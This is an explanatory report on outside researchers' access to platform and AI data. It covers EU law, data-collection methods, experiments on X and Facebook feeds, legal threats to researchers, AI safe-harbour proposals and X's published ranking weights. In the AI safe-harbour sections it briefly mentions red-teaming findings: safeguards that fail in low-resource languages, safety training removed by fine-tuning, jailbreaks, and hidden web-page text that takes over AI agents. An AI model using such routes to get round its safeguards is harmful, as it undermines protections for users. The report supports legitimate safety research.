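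Researchers can request the data used to personalise recommendations and data on moderation systems, including records of changes to those systems. The list of data they can request does not mention the source code or weights of a ranking model, but it gives only examples. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that platforms have a separate duty to explain their algorithms to regulators. A platform could use that duty to argue that lawmakers meant regulators, not researchers, to inspect the system itself.

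Internal documents are the most doubtful case. Van de Kerkhof considers it unclear whether the right extends to policy documents, or to inferred data, which a platform has worked out about a user rather than recorded directly. If TikTok had inferred that a girl was interested in losing weight, the diet study would need that inference. Goanta and Iamnitchi's request for internal guidelines could have tested whether guidelines count as data, but their published account of the refusal doesn't mention a ruling on that point.

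Meta made a more practical objection, that platforms shouldn't have to build new logging systems to create data. The delegated act partly accepts this, since it gives the non-existence of data as an example of a valid reason for not supplying them. But it is hard to define which data already exist. If TikTok keeps viewing histories in one database and users' ages in another, combining them produces a new dataset, even though TikTok already held every fact in it. It would be unreasonable for TikTok to refuse that request on the grounds that the data don't exist, as it might refuse a request to start recording something new.

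A coordinator also has few ways to check a platform's claim that it doesn't have the data. A complete catalogue would help, but Weller called the existing ones superficial. According to Annabell, Meta and Google mostly link to datasets and interfaces they already offer, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu publish tables of mostly numerical measures. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, has the broadest catalogue, which includes A/B tests and documents about moderation. Its catalogue is some evidence that a platform can describe such material publicly without revealing much, although a retailer's experiments may be less sensitive than a social network's.

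### Trade secrets and users' privacy

During the consultations, platforms argued that their data were too sensitive to entrust to researchers, who might handle them carelessly. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell data to customers. This is a fair point about some of the data but probably not all of it, since an advertiser who pays to reach teenagers doesn't receive each teenager's viewing history.

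The law deals with trade secrets mainly by changing how researchers see the data. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations are not an automatic reason to refuse access, but they can justify stricter conditions, such as a confidentiality agreement or a secure environment. These conditions work well for a table of viewing records, but less well when the finding itself would reveal the secret, such as the exact weight TikTok gives to the time a user spends on a video. Because the researchers have promised to publish their results, the coordinator would need to settle in advance how much detail they can include.

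Both the platform and the researchers need a legal basis for handling personal data. The platform's basis is its legal obligation to share the data once the coordinator requests it. The researchers have to show that they have their own basis under EU privacy law and that they have assessed the risks. Many will have to do this, because 53% of the Irish survey's respondents expected to ask for pseudonymised records of individuals, in which a code replaces the name, and 34% expected to ask for directly identifiable data. Pseudonymised records still count as personal data because someone may be able to link the code back to a person.

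Van de Kerkhof thinks the safeguards have gaps. Universities outside the EU can apply, including those in countries where privacy protection is weak or the government influences universities. An early draft required coordinators to consult a data protection authority, but the final version makes this optional. That avoids adding another overworked agency to a slow process, and a coordinator can keep the data inside a secure environment in Europe. But optional consultation leaves a difficult judgement about a foreign university's independence to an authority that mainly regulates media and online services.

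### ChatGPT as a search engine

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, the gaming platform Roblox and the discussion site Reddit under the DSA. It classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine because the chatbot can search the web and the DSA has no category for AI services. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December 2026 as the deadline for meeting the additional obligations.

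The route to public data will probably add little, since most conversations with ChatGPT are private, but the route to internal data could matter a great deal. The list of systemic risks includes effects on mental well-being and on children, so researchers could ask how often long conversations turn to self-harm, or how many minors OpenAI's age-prediction system still treats as adults. They could also ask which sources ChatGPT relies on when people in the EU ask about an election, or what the company learned from A/B tests when it changed the chatbot's tone.

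An application filed in the first week of January 2027 would not be due a decision until around the end of April, and OpenAI could then ask for changes. OpenAI could also argue that a search engine's duties don't cover conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web. Many of the conversations that worry psychologists are presumably of that kind.

The designation also leaves out most of what AI evaluators want. Article 40 gives researchers a right to data, not to run experiments on a model, so it doesn't entitle them to a helpful-only version or to more time before a release. The right concerns a service that the public uses, so it would be a poor way to study models that a company keeps for internal use. It also doesn't cover chatbots that the Commission hasn't designated, such as Anthropic's Claude. The EU's AI Act is better suited to questions about dangerous abilities, but it gives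 powers to the AI Office rather than rights to researchers.

### Britain and the United States

Britain has the legal basis for a similar system but has not finished building one. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers require online services, by regulation, to give researchers information for studies of online safety. The independent intermediary that the British taskforce recommended could run the system.

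The United States has no comparable federal law. Senators from both parties introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023, but Congress did not pass either version. The bill would have required platforms to supply data to research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. A new attempt would probably face a challenge on free-speech grounds. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A court might be more lenient toward a requirement to give researchers data, since that differs from making platforms describe their policies on contested speech.

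British and American researchers, who together made up 19% of the respondents to the Irish survey, can also use the European right, but they have to show that their study concerns a risk in the EU. A team in Michigan could use Article 40 to study what TikTok recommends to teenagers in Germany, and could request American data if it needed a comparison, but it couldn't use the article to study American teenagers alone.

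## Research without the company's permission

Researchers who can't get a company's consent, or can't wait for a regulator's decision, sometimes collect the evidence themselves. They can study anything a user can see. But the company can close their accounts or sue them, and since 2025 foreign researchers who study platforms have also risked losing their US visas.

### Five methods

Scraping means using a program to copy web pages automatically. Researchers can use it to collect public posts, the number of likes a post received and the list of accounts someone follows, but not to find out who saw a post or why the platform showed it to them. Scrapers also miss anything that disappeared before the page was copied, and platforms try to block them, which can leave gaps in the data partway through a study.

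Test accounts can show what a platform recommends. A researcher might register several pairs of accounts that differ only in the age they declare, have them linger on the same diet videos, and compare what the platform recommends next. Because she controls everything the accounts do, she can attribute a consistent difference to the declared age, but she can't tell how many real teenagers see the same thing. In November 2023 the campaign group Media Matters reported that X had placed large companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X objected that the group had used an account that followed only extremists and major brands, and had kept refreshing the page until the pairings appeared. Even if this is accurate, the advertisements did appear beside the posts, so the test showed that X's safeguards could fail, though not how often they failed for ordinary users.

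In data donation, volunteers download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers, or install a browser extension that copies what appears on their screens. This is one of the few ways to learn what a platform showed to a particular person. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and a donated feed can contain posts by friends who never agreed to take part.

Researchers can also use a browser extension to run experiments by changing what volunteers see. The extension intercepts posts before they appear on the screen and reorders them, so researchers can compare people who saw the new order with people who saw the original. It can't rearrange posts that the platform never sent, though, and extensions generally don't work in phone apps, where many people do most of their scrolling.

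Anyone with an account can test a public AI model without asking the company. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists weaknesses that outsiders found in released models. Some safeguards failed when users wrote in languages with little training data, and some researchers removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning it through the company's own interface. These tests examine the product that people use. But when a chatbot refuses a request, outsiders often can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter, so they don't know whether the model would be safe without the filter.

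### Reordering the feed on X

Experiments on a platform's features usually need the platform's collaboration, which is rare, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, a commentary in Science. The commentary accompanied a study done without that collaboration, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, 2025), which tested whether hostile political posts make Americans colder towards the other party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had released an earlier version in 2024 as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

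When a participant opened X's "For You" feed, the team's extension sent the posts to a server, where a language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, such as distrust of other people and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The server then returned the feed in its new order. This added about three seconds, so the team delayed the control groups' feeds by the same amount.

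The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the researchers changed nothing for the first three. Of the 1,256 people who completed it, 727 took part in a trial that moved hostile posts far down the feed. The other 529 took part in a trial that added hostile posts. The team had to take these from other participants' feeds because it had no access to all the posts on X. Each trial had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

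In the first trial, exposure to hostile posts fell by 91%, and participants were 2.11 points warmer than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the second, exposure rose by 23%, and participants were 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, the first effect should have been about four times as large as the second. The intervals are wide enough to allow for that ratio, so the experiment shows the direction of the effects more clearly than their size.

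Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The comparison makes the effects sound more lasting than the evidence supports, because the final survey took place only a day after the experiment. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling the calmer feed, but the final survey detected no difference in either emotion.

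The experiment is good evidence that the order of posts on X can change how people feel about their political opponents. It doesn't show that X's own algorithm makes people more hostile, because no group used X without that algorithm. Piccardi and colleagues think X probably amplifies hostile posts, because its ranking favours posts that attract engagement, and political posts attract more engagement than others. But in their data, hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones, so their reasoning supports the claim that X amplifies political posts, but not that it favours hostile ones.

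The participants were also unusual in that they were all Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. At one of the two recruitment companies, 4,293 people began the screening and 1,753 got the extension working, mainly because the others had unsupported devices or browsers.

Keeping volunteers is difficult too. Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, applied the method to Facebook and Reddit as well as X. Their extension reached 17,095 people, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. The people who stay may be more patient or more interested in the subject than those who leave, so a long experiment can end with a less typical sample than it started with.

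### Comparing X's two feeds

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the ranking that X actually used. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. This let the researchers run an experiment by paying people to use one or the other.

The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the feeds for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

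Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The shift on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these views, and neither change affected party loyalty or feelings towards the other party.

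The accounts people followed may explain the difference. Users who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists, and they would have kept seeing those activists' posts after switching it off. This could also explain why an earlier experiment that academics ran with Meta's cooperation found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so their reaction to the algorithm might not be typical.

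To see what the algorithm promoted, the team asked participants to run an extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed. Only 784 people did so after the first survey, about 13% of those who had completed it. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of their algorithmic feeds and 14.6% of their chronological ones. For posts from news organisations, the shares were 11.3% and 26.7%.

These figures show what X's ranking did, but not why. X might have deliberately favoured conservative posts, or the algorithm might have rewarded popular posts, many of which happened to be written by conservative activists. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how the algorithm weighs each signal. X could also have changed the algorithm during the seven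 weeks without the researchers knowing.

The two experiments tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though only Piccardi and colleagues found a change in feelings towards the other party. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one kind of post, while Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds that X offered, which differed less sharply. The first experiment is better evidence of what a platform could achieve by changing its ranking, and the second of the effects X's ranking was already having.

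### Bans and lawsuits

Facebook publishes an archive of political advertisements, but in 2020 it did not show how advertisers had chosen their audiences. Researchers at New York University built a browser extension, Ad Observer, to find out. Thousands of volunteers installed the extension, which copied the advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they saw them. The researchers published the results through a project called the Ad Observatory.

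In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the project stop. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to the advertising archive's data interface and to CrowdTangle. Facebook said the extension broke its rules against scraping and that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required it to act. An FTC official replied within days that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook never sued, so no court decided whether the ban was justified.

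The dispute led researchers to organise. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the coalition formed in 2022 after Meta's demand to two of the NYU researchers and now has about 500 members in 47 countries.

In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation. CCDH had scraped posts from X and published reports criticising the company for leaving harmful ones up. X sued for breach of its terms of service, among other claims, and accused the group of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024. The judge wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", Kolodny reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit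 CCDH thrown out*. X said it would appeal.

The ruling gives scrapers limited protection because X sought compensation for losing advertisers who had read the reports, not for harm the scraping did to its servers. A platform that could prove technical damage, or that sued somewhere with weaker protection for speech, might do better. X has also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore over its advertising tests. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that an American appeals court let those cases continue because Media Matters had waited too long to challenge them. The group said it had already spent millions of dollars on the dispute. Few university research teams could afford that, even if they expected to win.

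Terms of service are a contract, so a researcher who breaks them may lose her account or have to pay damages. Computer misuse law can be more serious. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers access to a computer without authorisation, or beyond what the owner authorised, and many violations are crimes. In 2022 a federal appeals court held, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the analytics company hiQ, that scraping pages open to everyone probably doesn't break the Act, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The Act is a greater risk for researchers who have to log in, which is necessary to use test accounts and most AI models.

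AI companies have used similar arguments. Longpre and colleagues note that when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have claims dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A company can also sue a researcher under American copyright law for bypassing a technical barrier that protects copyrighted material.

The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It also doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, says Ilona Cohen, the legal chief of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). A chatbot that encourages self-harm, for example, is dangerous but may have no security flaw.

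### Subpoenas and visas

Some of the most serious consequences have come from the US government. A House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was a form of censorship. Under pressure from that inquiry, demands for documents and private lawsuits, the Observatory lost its funding and leadership and wound down.

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who "censor" Americans. That December the State Department told consular officers to look for work in fact-checking, content moderation and online safety when reviewing skilled-worker visa applications. After the EU fined X the same month, Rubio barred Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), and four others from the country, accusing them of leading efforts to coerce American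 platforms into suppressing opinions they opposed. He also declared Ahmed deportable, although Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident. Ahmed obtained a court order against his detention.

CCDH campaigns as well as doing research, pressing platforms and advertisers to act on its findings. But the instructions to consular officers also covered people who only check facts or study misinformation. Some of the coalition's foreign members narrowed their research or stopped attending conferences, and the coalition suspended its in-person events in the United States. American members lost colleagues from joint projects.

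The coalition sued in March 2026. The government argued that the coalition had suffered no injury, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026). On 14 July the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy while the case continues, concluding that it probably violates the First Amendment by penalising people for their viewpoint. The ruling is preliminary, so a foreign researcher planning several years of work in the United States still can't be sure of staying.

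### A safe harbour for AI research

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer an independent appeal if it did. Researchers need the second promise too, because losing an account can end a project even if the company never sues.

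The proposal followed a review of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Their terms generally prohibited the tests that reveal safety problems, such as getting past a model's safeguards. Several companies had safe harbours, but mainly for traditional security research, like finding ways into other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

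Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, which makes it hard to judge how common the problem was. In the case they did describe, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees. Of the seven companies, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have any process for appealing enforcement decisions.

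More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", but the exact scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by several of the same researchers, repeated their finding that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

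In January 2026, HackerOne published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any company can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and agrees not to sue, even if the researcher bypassed a technical barrier. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make known, at her request, that she acted in good faith. The statement provides no appeal against a suspended account and doesn't give an outsider the final say on what counts as good faith. CyberScoop's article about the launch named no AI developer that had adopted the statement, and described OpenAI and Anthropic as controlling their own programmes more tightly.

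Those two companies have mostly expanded the ways to report problems. OpenAI (2026) launched a public programme in March that pays for reports of some safety flaws, such as hidden text on a web page that takes control of a user's AI agent. General jailbreaks don't qualify, and the announcement doesn't mention legal protection. A separate OpenAI programme for biological risks accepts jailbreaks, but researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

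Anthropic says in its policy on HackerOne that it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its rules, but it reserves "final and sole discretion" over the decision. In July 2026 it also opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 that could help with cyberattacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. These programmes can help researchers who have found the kind of flaw the company wants to hear about, but they offer less to someone who wants to publish evidence that a chatbot is politically biased.

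### Testing the companies' case

Companies have good reasons to worry about privacy. The academic whose app supplied Cambridge Analytica had collected data on people who installed it and on their Facebook friends, who had never agreed. But requiring permission did not prevent the misuse. He collected the data through an interface that Facebook provided, then passed them on against Facebook's rules.

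Facebook's comparison with Ad Observer was weak, because the extension collected advertisements rather than people's private posts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed its public code and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about friends. Facebook's argument would be stronger against an extension that copies a whole feed. Gauthier and colleagues' extension saved posts to a file on the participant's computer, which the participant could choose to upload. This protects the participant, but not friends whose posts are in the file. On Facebook, where many posts are meant only for friends, researchers would also need to remove names and private posts before the data left the computer.

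Platforms also have to stop abusive scrapers, such as companies that collect photographs for facial recognition, and a researcher's program can look the same to the platform as an abusive one. Longpre and colleagues would base legal protection on what researchers do rather than who they are. A scraper who sold people's data would lose the protection and could be sued. This should preserve most of the deterrent, but a court can't make data private again after it leaks. A promise not to sue researchers therefore needs to come with limits on how they collect and store sensitive data.

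AI companies fear that a malicious user will claim to be a researcher, or that a real researcher will publish a method for producing something dangerous. The proposed rules require researchers to report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. That gives the company time to fix a jailbreak, but instructions for making a pathogen would be just as dangerous after that. In such cases, the rules would need to let researchers publish that a safeguard failed without revealing what the model produced. Some tests, such as generating images of child abuse, can also be illegal, and a company can't exempt researchers from criminal law.

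Protecting accounts is harder than promising not to sue, because the company has to recognise a researcher before or soon after its systems ban her. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. If one in 100,000 of those bans hit a good-faith researcher, that would be 114 people. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits vet researchers and give them access keys, with each institution responsible for any misuse. This would make impostors easier to catch, but independent journalists and artists, like the one Midjourney suspended, might have no institution to vouch for them. They would depend on appeals, which someone other than the company would need to decide.

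## Ranking and recommendation algorithms

Outsiders can collect feeds and measure what a platform showed people, but they usually can't tell why it ranked some posts above others. Gauthier and colleagues found more conservative posts in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one, but couldn't determine whether X favoured them deliberately. X has now published much of its ranking code, so its "For You" feed is the best example of how ranking works and how much researchers can learn from code.

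### How a platform ranks a feed

When a user opens X, the system first gathers candidates, the posts it might show her. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts she follows, and another called Phoenix finds posts that might interest her from accounts she doesn't follow. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code X published in August 2026, this produces a few thousand candidates.

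Phoenix then predicts how she would react to each candidate. It makes about sixty predictions per post, including the probability that she will like it, reply to it or report it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ wᵢ·pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of reaction i, and wᵢ is the weight for that reaction. X's staff choose these weights. (AI researchers also use "weights" for the numbers inside a model such as Phoenix, which training sets.)

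The system then multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75 and the score of an author's second post by 0.625. It selects 50 posts to show about 35, which leaves spares for those that fail a final round of checks.

Filters act before and after scoring. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the release, explains that the early filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts she has blocked. The later ones look for labels such as spam, abuse or sexual content, and are stricter with strangers' posts. An author whose post is labelled spam may therefore still get responses from her followers but stop gaining new readers.

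### Two posts and three sets of weights

Suppose the model predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 3%. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.07.

*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* reports that in 2023 X published a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. With those weights, B ranks first by 0.425 to 0.185. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported different weights for the same release, with a reply worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes. X updated the file once soon after publishing it, which may explain the difference. B ranks first under either set of weights, because it does so whenever a reply counts for more than three times as much as a like.

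In August 2026 a like still had a weight of 0.5, but a reply had a weight of only 5, so B would outscore A by 0.17 to 0.10. The same release gave a report a weight of −234. If the model also predicted a 0.03% chance that the user would report B, B's score would fall by 0.07, making it equal to A's.

The weights in X's code multiply the model's predictions for one viewer, not the likes and reports a post has already received. Some readers of the code concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note the next day to correct them. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to affect the score.

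The ranking depends on the trained model's predictions as well as the weights. If the model had put the chance of a reply to B at 0.5% instead of 3%, B's score under the August weights would be 0.045 and A would rank above it. An outsider who wants to know what a particular user sees therefore needs the weights, the trained model, the user's history and the pool of candidates, because the code alone shows only how scores are calculated.

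### X's code releases from 2023 to 2026

Twitter (now X) first published its recommendation code in March 2023. NYU researchers noted that the release lacked key parameters, model weights and the data. The weights in the example came from an explanatory file released with the code.

Readers also found labels in the code such as "author_is_elon" and "author_is_republican". *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, treats parts of the earlier code as direct evidence that the platform favoured Elon Musk's posts. The technologist Anil Dash told Fortune (2023) that the labels probably had a boring explanation. Twitter said it used them only to collect statistics. A label shows that a company tracked a group of authors. To find out whether the company boosted them, a researcher would also need to see where the scoring used the label, or how widely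 the group's posts spread.

Old code can still support an argument about a system's design. Amnesty International's *X's Recommender System and the 2024 Racist Riots* (2025) used code released in 2023 to argue that X's ranking rewarded outrage without adequate safeguards. That argument is reasonable as a claim about the design, but X could have changed the weights many times before the riots, which took place in Britain in the summer of 2024.

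X released new code in January 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), Musk had promised to publish everything that determined which posts and advertisements users saw, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed. But Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reported that X now left out the weights "for security reasons". X also gave no information about the training data. Even where the code was complete, it was in one respect less informative than in 2023, because a single trained model had replaced hundreds of rules written by engineers. Leibniz-HBI points out that any bias would now be in that model, where nobody can find it by reading code.

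*X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* describes another version, which X released in May, still without the weights. In July, Musk promised to publish the whole codebase after a security review. The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) reports that X would also invite outsiders to check that the public code matched the code running on its servers.

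The 13 August release was much more useful. It contained the weights, the filters, the spam-scoring systems, and the code for training Phoenix. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes TechCrunch, says the release made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said outsiders could run parts of the system themselves. X also started testing a page where some users can download monthly totals of the labels that may have limited their posts.

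X supplied synthetic data for experiments instead of user records. Researchers can use the data to check that the software works and to see how changing the weights reorders a set of posts, but a model trained on invented users won't predict how real ones behave. X also withheld some details to prevent people from exploiting them. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* is about these omissions.

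The weights have also changed since August. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from December, the marketer Mick reports that the weight for a like has risen to 0.708, while the weight for "not interested" has changed several times, from −43.2 to −55.72. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so the penalty has shrunk slightly relative to a like, from 86 times its weight to 79, although Mick presents the change as a harsher penalty. He also notes that the public code is missing a switch that controls whether X discounts posts written to attract replies. His figures come from his own AI-assisted reading, so a researcher would want to confirm them, which X's public record makes possible.

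Outside researchers can't easily confirm that X runs the code it publishes. No outside reviewer appears to have published the check that Musk promised. Some settings also depend on a user's experimental group, so two people may have different algorithms on the same day. A researcher could partly test whether X uses the published code by collecting real feeds and checking whether the published rules predict their order, but she would need the model's predictions for those users, which X doesn't release.

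Researchers therefore still need to study the feed itself. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) describes research that found X increases engagement by getting users to argue in the replies. A large weight on replies would be consistent with that finding, but the weight is the same for friendly and furious replies, so nobody could have learned from it which kind X was getting.

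### What the other platforms disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms can do this in words, without publishing the weights their systems use. The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

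| Platform | What it discloses about ranking | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| X | Code, weights, filters and training code; label totals for some users | The user data behind the live model, some details that people could exploit, and proof that the public code is what runs |
| Meta | "System cards" that describe the signals and predictions behind its feeds; the kinds of content it demotes; lists of the most viewed posts | Code, weights, trained models and the scores of individual posts |
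| TikTok | A general description of its signals; short explanations of why a video appeared; supervised viewing of code for some visitors | Weights, trained models and the scores of individual videos |
| YouTube | A general description of its signals; papers by Google engineers on earlier designs | Current code, weights, trained models and the scores of individual videos |

The Google papers confirm that YouTube has used the same general method. In 2016, Covington, Adams and Sargin described a system that first selected hundreds of candidates from millions of videos and then ranked them by expected viewing time. A 2019 paper described a system that combined predictions of several kinds of behaviour, using weights that engineers tuned by hand. Neither paper gives the values of the weights, and YouTube may have changed the design since then.

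TikTok has opened what it calls transparency centres in cities including Los Angeles, Dublin and Singapore. Journalists who visited the Los Angeles centre in 2023 tried a simplified simulation of the recommendation system. Visitors had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the source code. An expert who read the code there might find a rule that an engineer had written, such as one demoting videos that contain certain words, but couldn't find out what the trained model had learned from users or take the code away to test it.

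Control of TikTok's algorithm has received more political attention than researchers' access to it. A 2024 US law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the US service. A joint venture took over in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15% of it, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The venture said it would retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud.

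Oracle is also responsible for checking the security of a system it partly owns. The announced terms did not give independent researchers access to the model. Retraining may also cause the American and European versions of TikTok to rank the same video differently, which would make a finding about German teenagers weaker evidence about American ones.

### The experiments around the 2020 US election

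The most ambitious study of ranking from inside a company took place at Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of 17 outside academics who worked with Meta's staff. Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics. The team registered its hypotheses and methods in advance, and the academics had the final say over the papers' text.

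Users agreed to take part and answered surveys, and the team assigned them at random to an ordinary account or an altered one.

| What changed | Participants | Length | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts appeared newest first | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | 3 months | Less time on the platform; more political and untrustworthy content; no detectable change in polarisation |
| Reshared posts disappeared from the feed | About 23,400 on Facebook | 3 months | Less political news, and less knowledge of the news; no detectable change in polarisation |
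| Posts from like-minded sources fell by about a third | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | Less uncivil language; no detectable change in attitudes |
| Users deactivated their account for payment | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks | Less political participation, mostly online; no detectable change in polarisation |

Guess and colleagues (2023) reported the first experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* The chronological feed greatly changed what people saw. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, though from a low base, while uncivil content fell. Users also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. After three months, users with the chronological feed and those with the usual feed had about the same political knowledge and feelings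 towards the other party.

With samples this size, the researchers would probably have noticed any effect that wasn't small. But the experiment changed only the participants' feeds. Their friends and the news organisations they followed still wrote for an audience that the algorithm chose. If everyone's feed became chronological, publishers might stop writing headlines to win engagement, and an experiment of this design could not detect the consequences.

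The participants had also used the algorithmic feed for years before the team switched it off. In the later experiment on X, switching the algorithm on changed people's views but switching it off did not, and Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers concluded the effects persist after the algorithm is switched off. A null result from switching off Facebook's algorithm is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm had never influenced anyone. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the 2023 papers added to the evidence that the platforms' key features don't by themselves cause harmful polarisation. But the experiments only tested changing those features for three months during one campaign.

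Meta held the data throughout. Its employees processed the raw records and ran the analyses of individual users' behaviour, following plans that the academics had helped to write. Outsiders can check the statistics using the de-identified data in SOMAR's archive, but they can't check how Meta produced the records.

#### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

In September 2024 Bagchi and colleagues challenged the chronological-feed study in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Around election day, about halfway through the experiment, Meta had introduced dozens of emergency measures, some of which changed the ranking to reduce false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that views of untrustworthy news on Facebook fell by about a quarter. The control group, which used the normal algorithm, therefore saw less untrustworthy news than usual.

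Suppose, for illustration, that untrustworthy sources normally make up 4% of an algorithmic feed and 5% of a chronological one. Switching to the chronological feed would then increase their share by 25%. If emergency measures cut their share of the algorithmic feed to 3%, the same switch would appear to increase it by 67%. Readers might conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation much better than it does.

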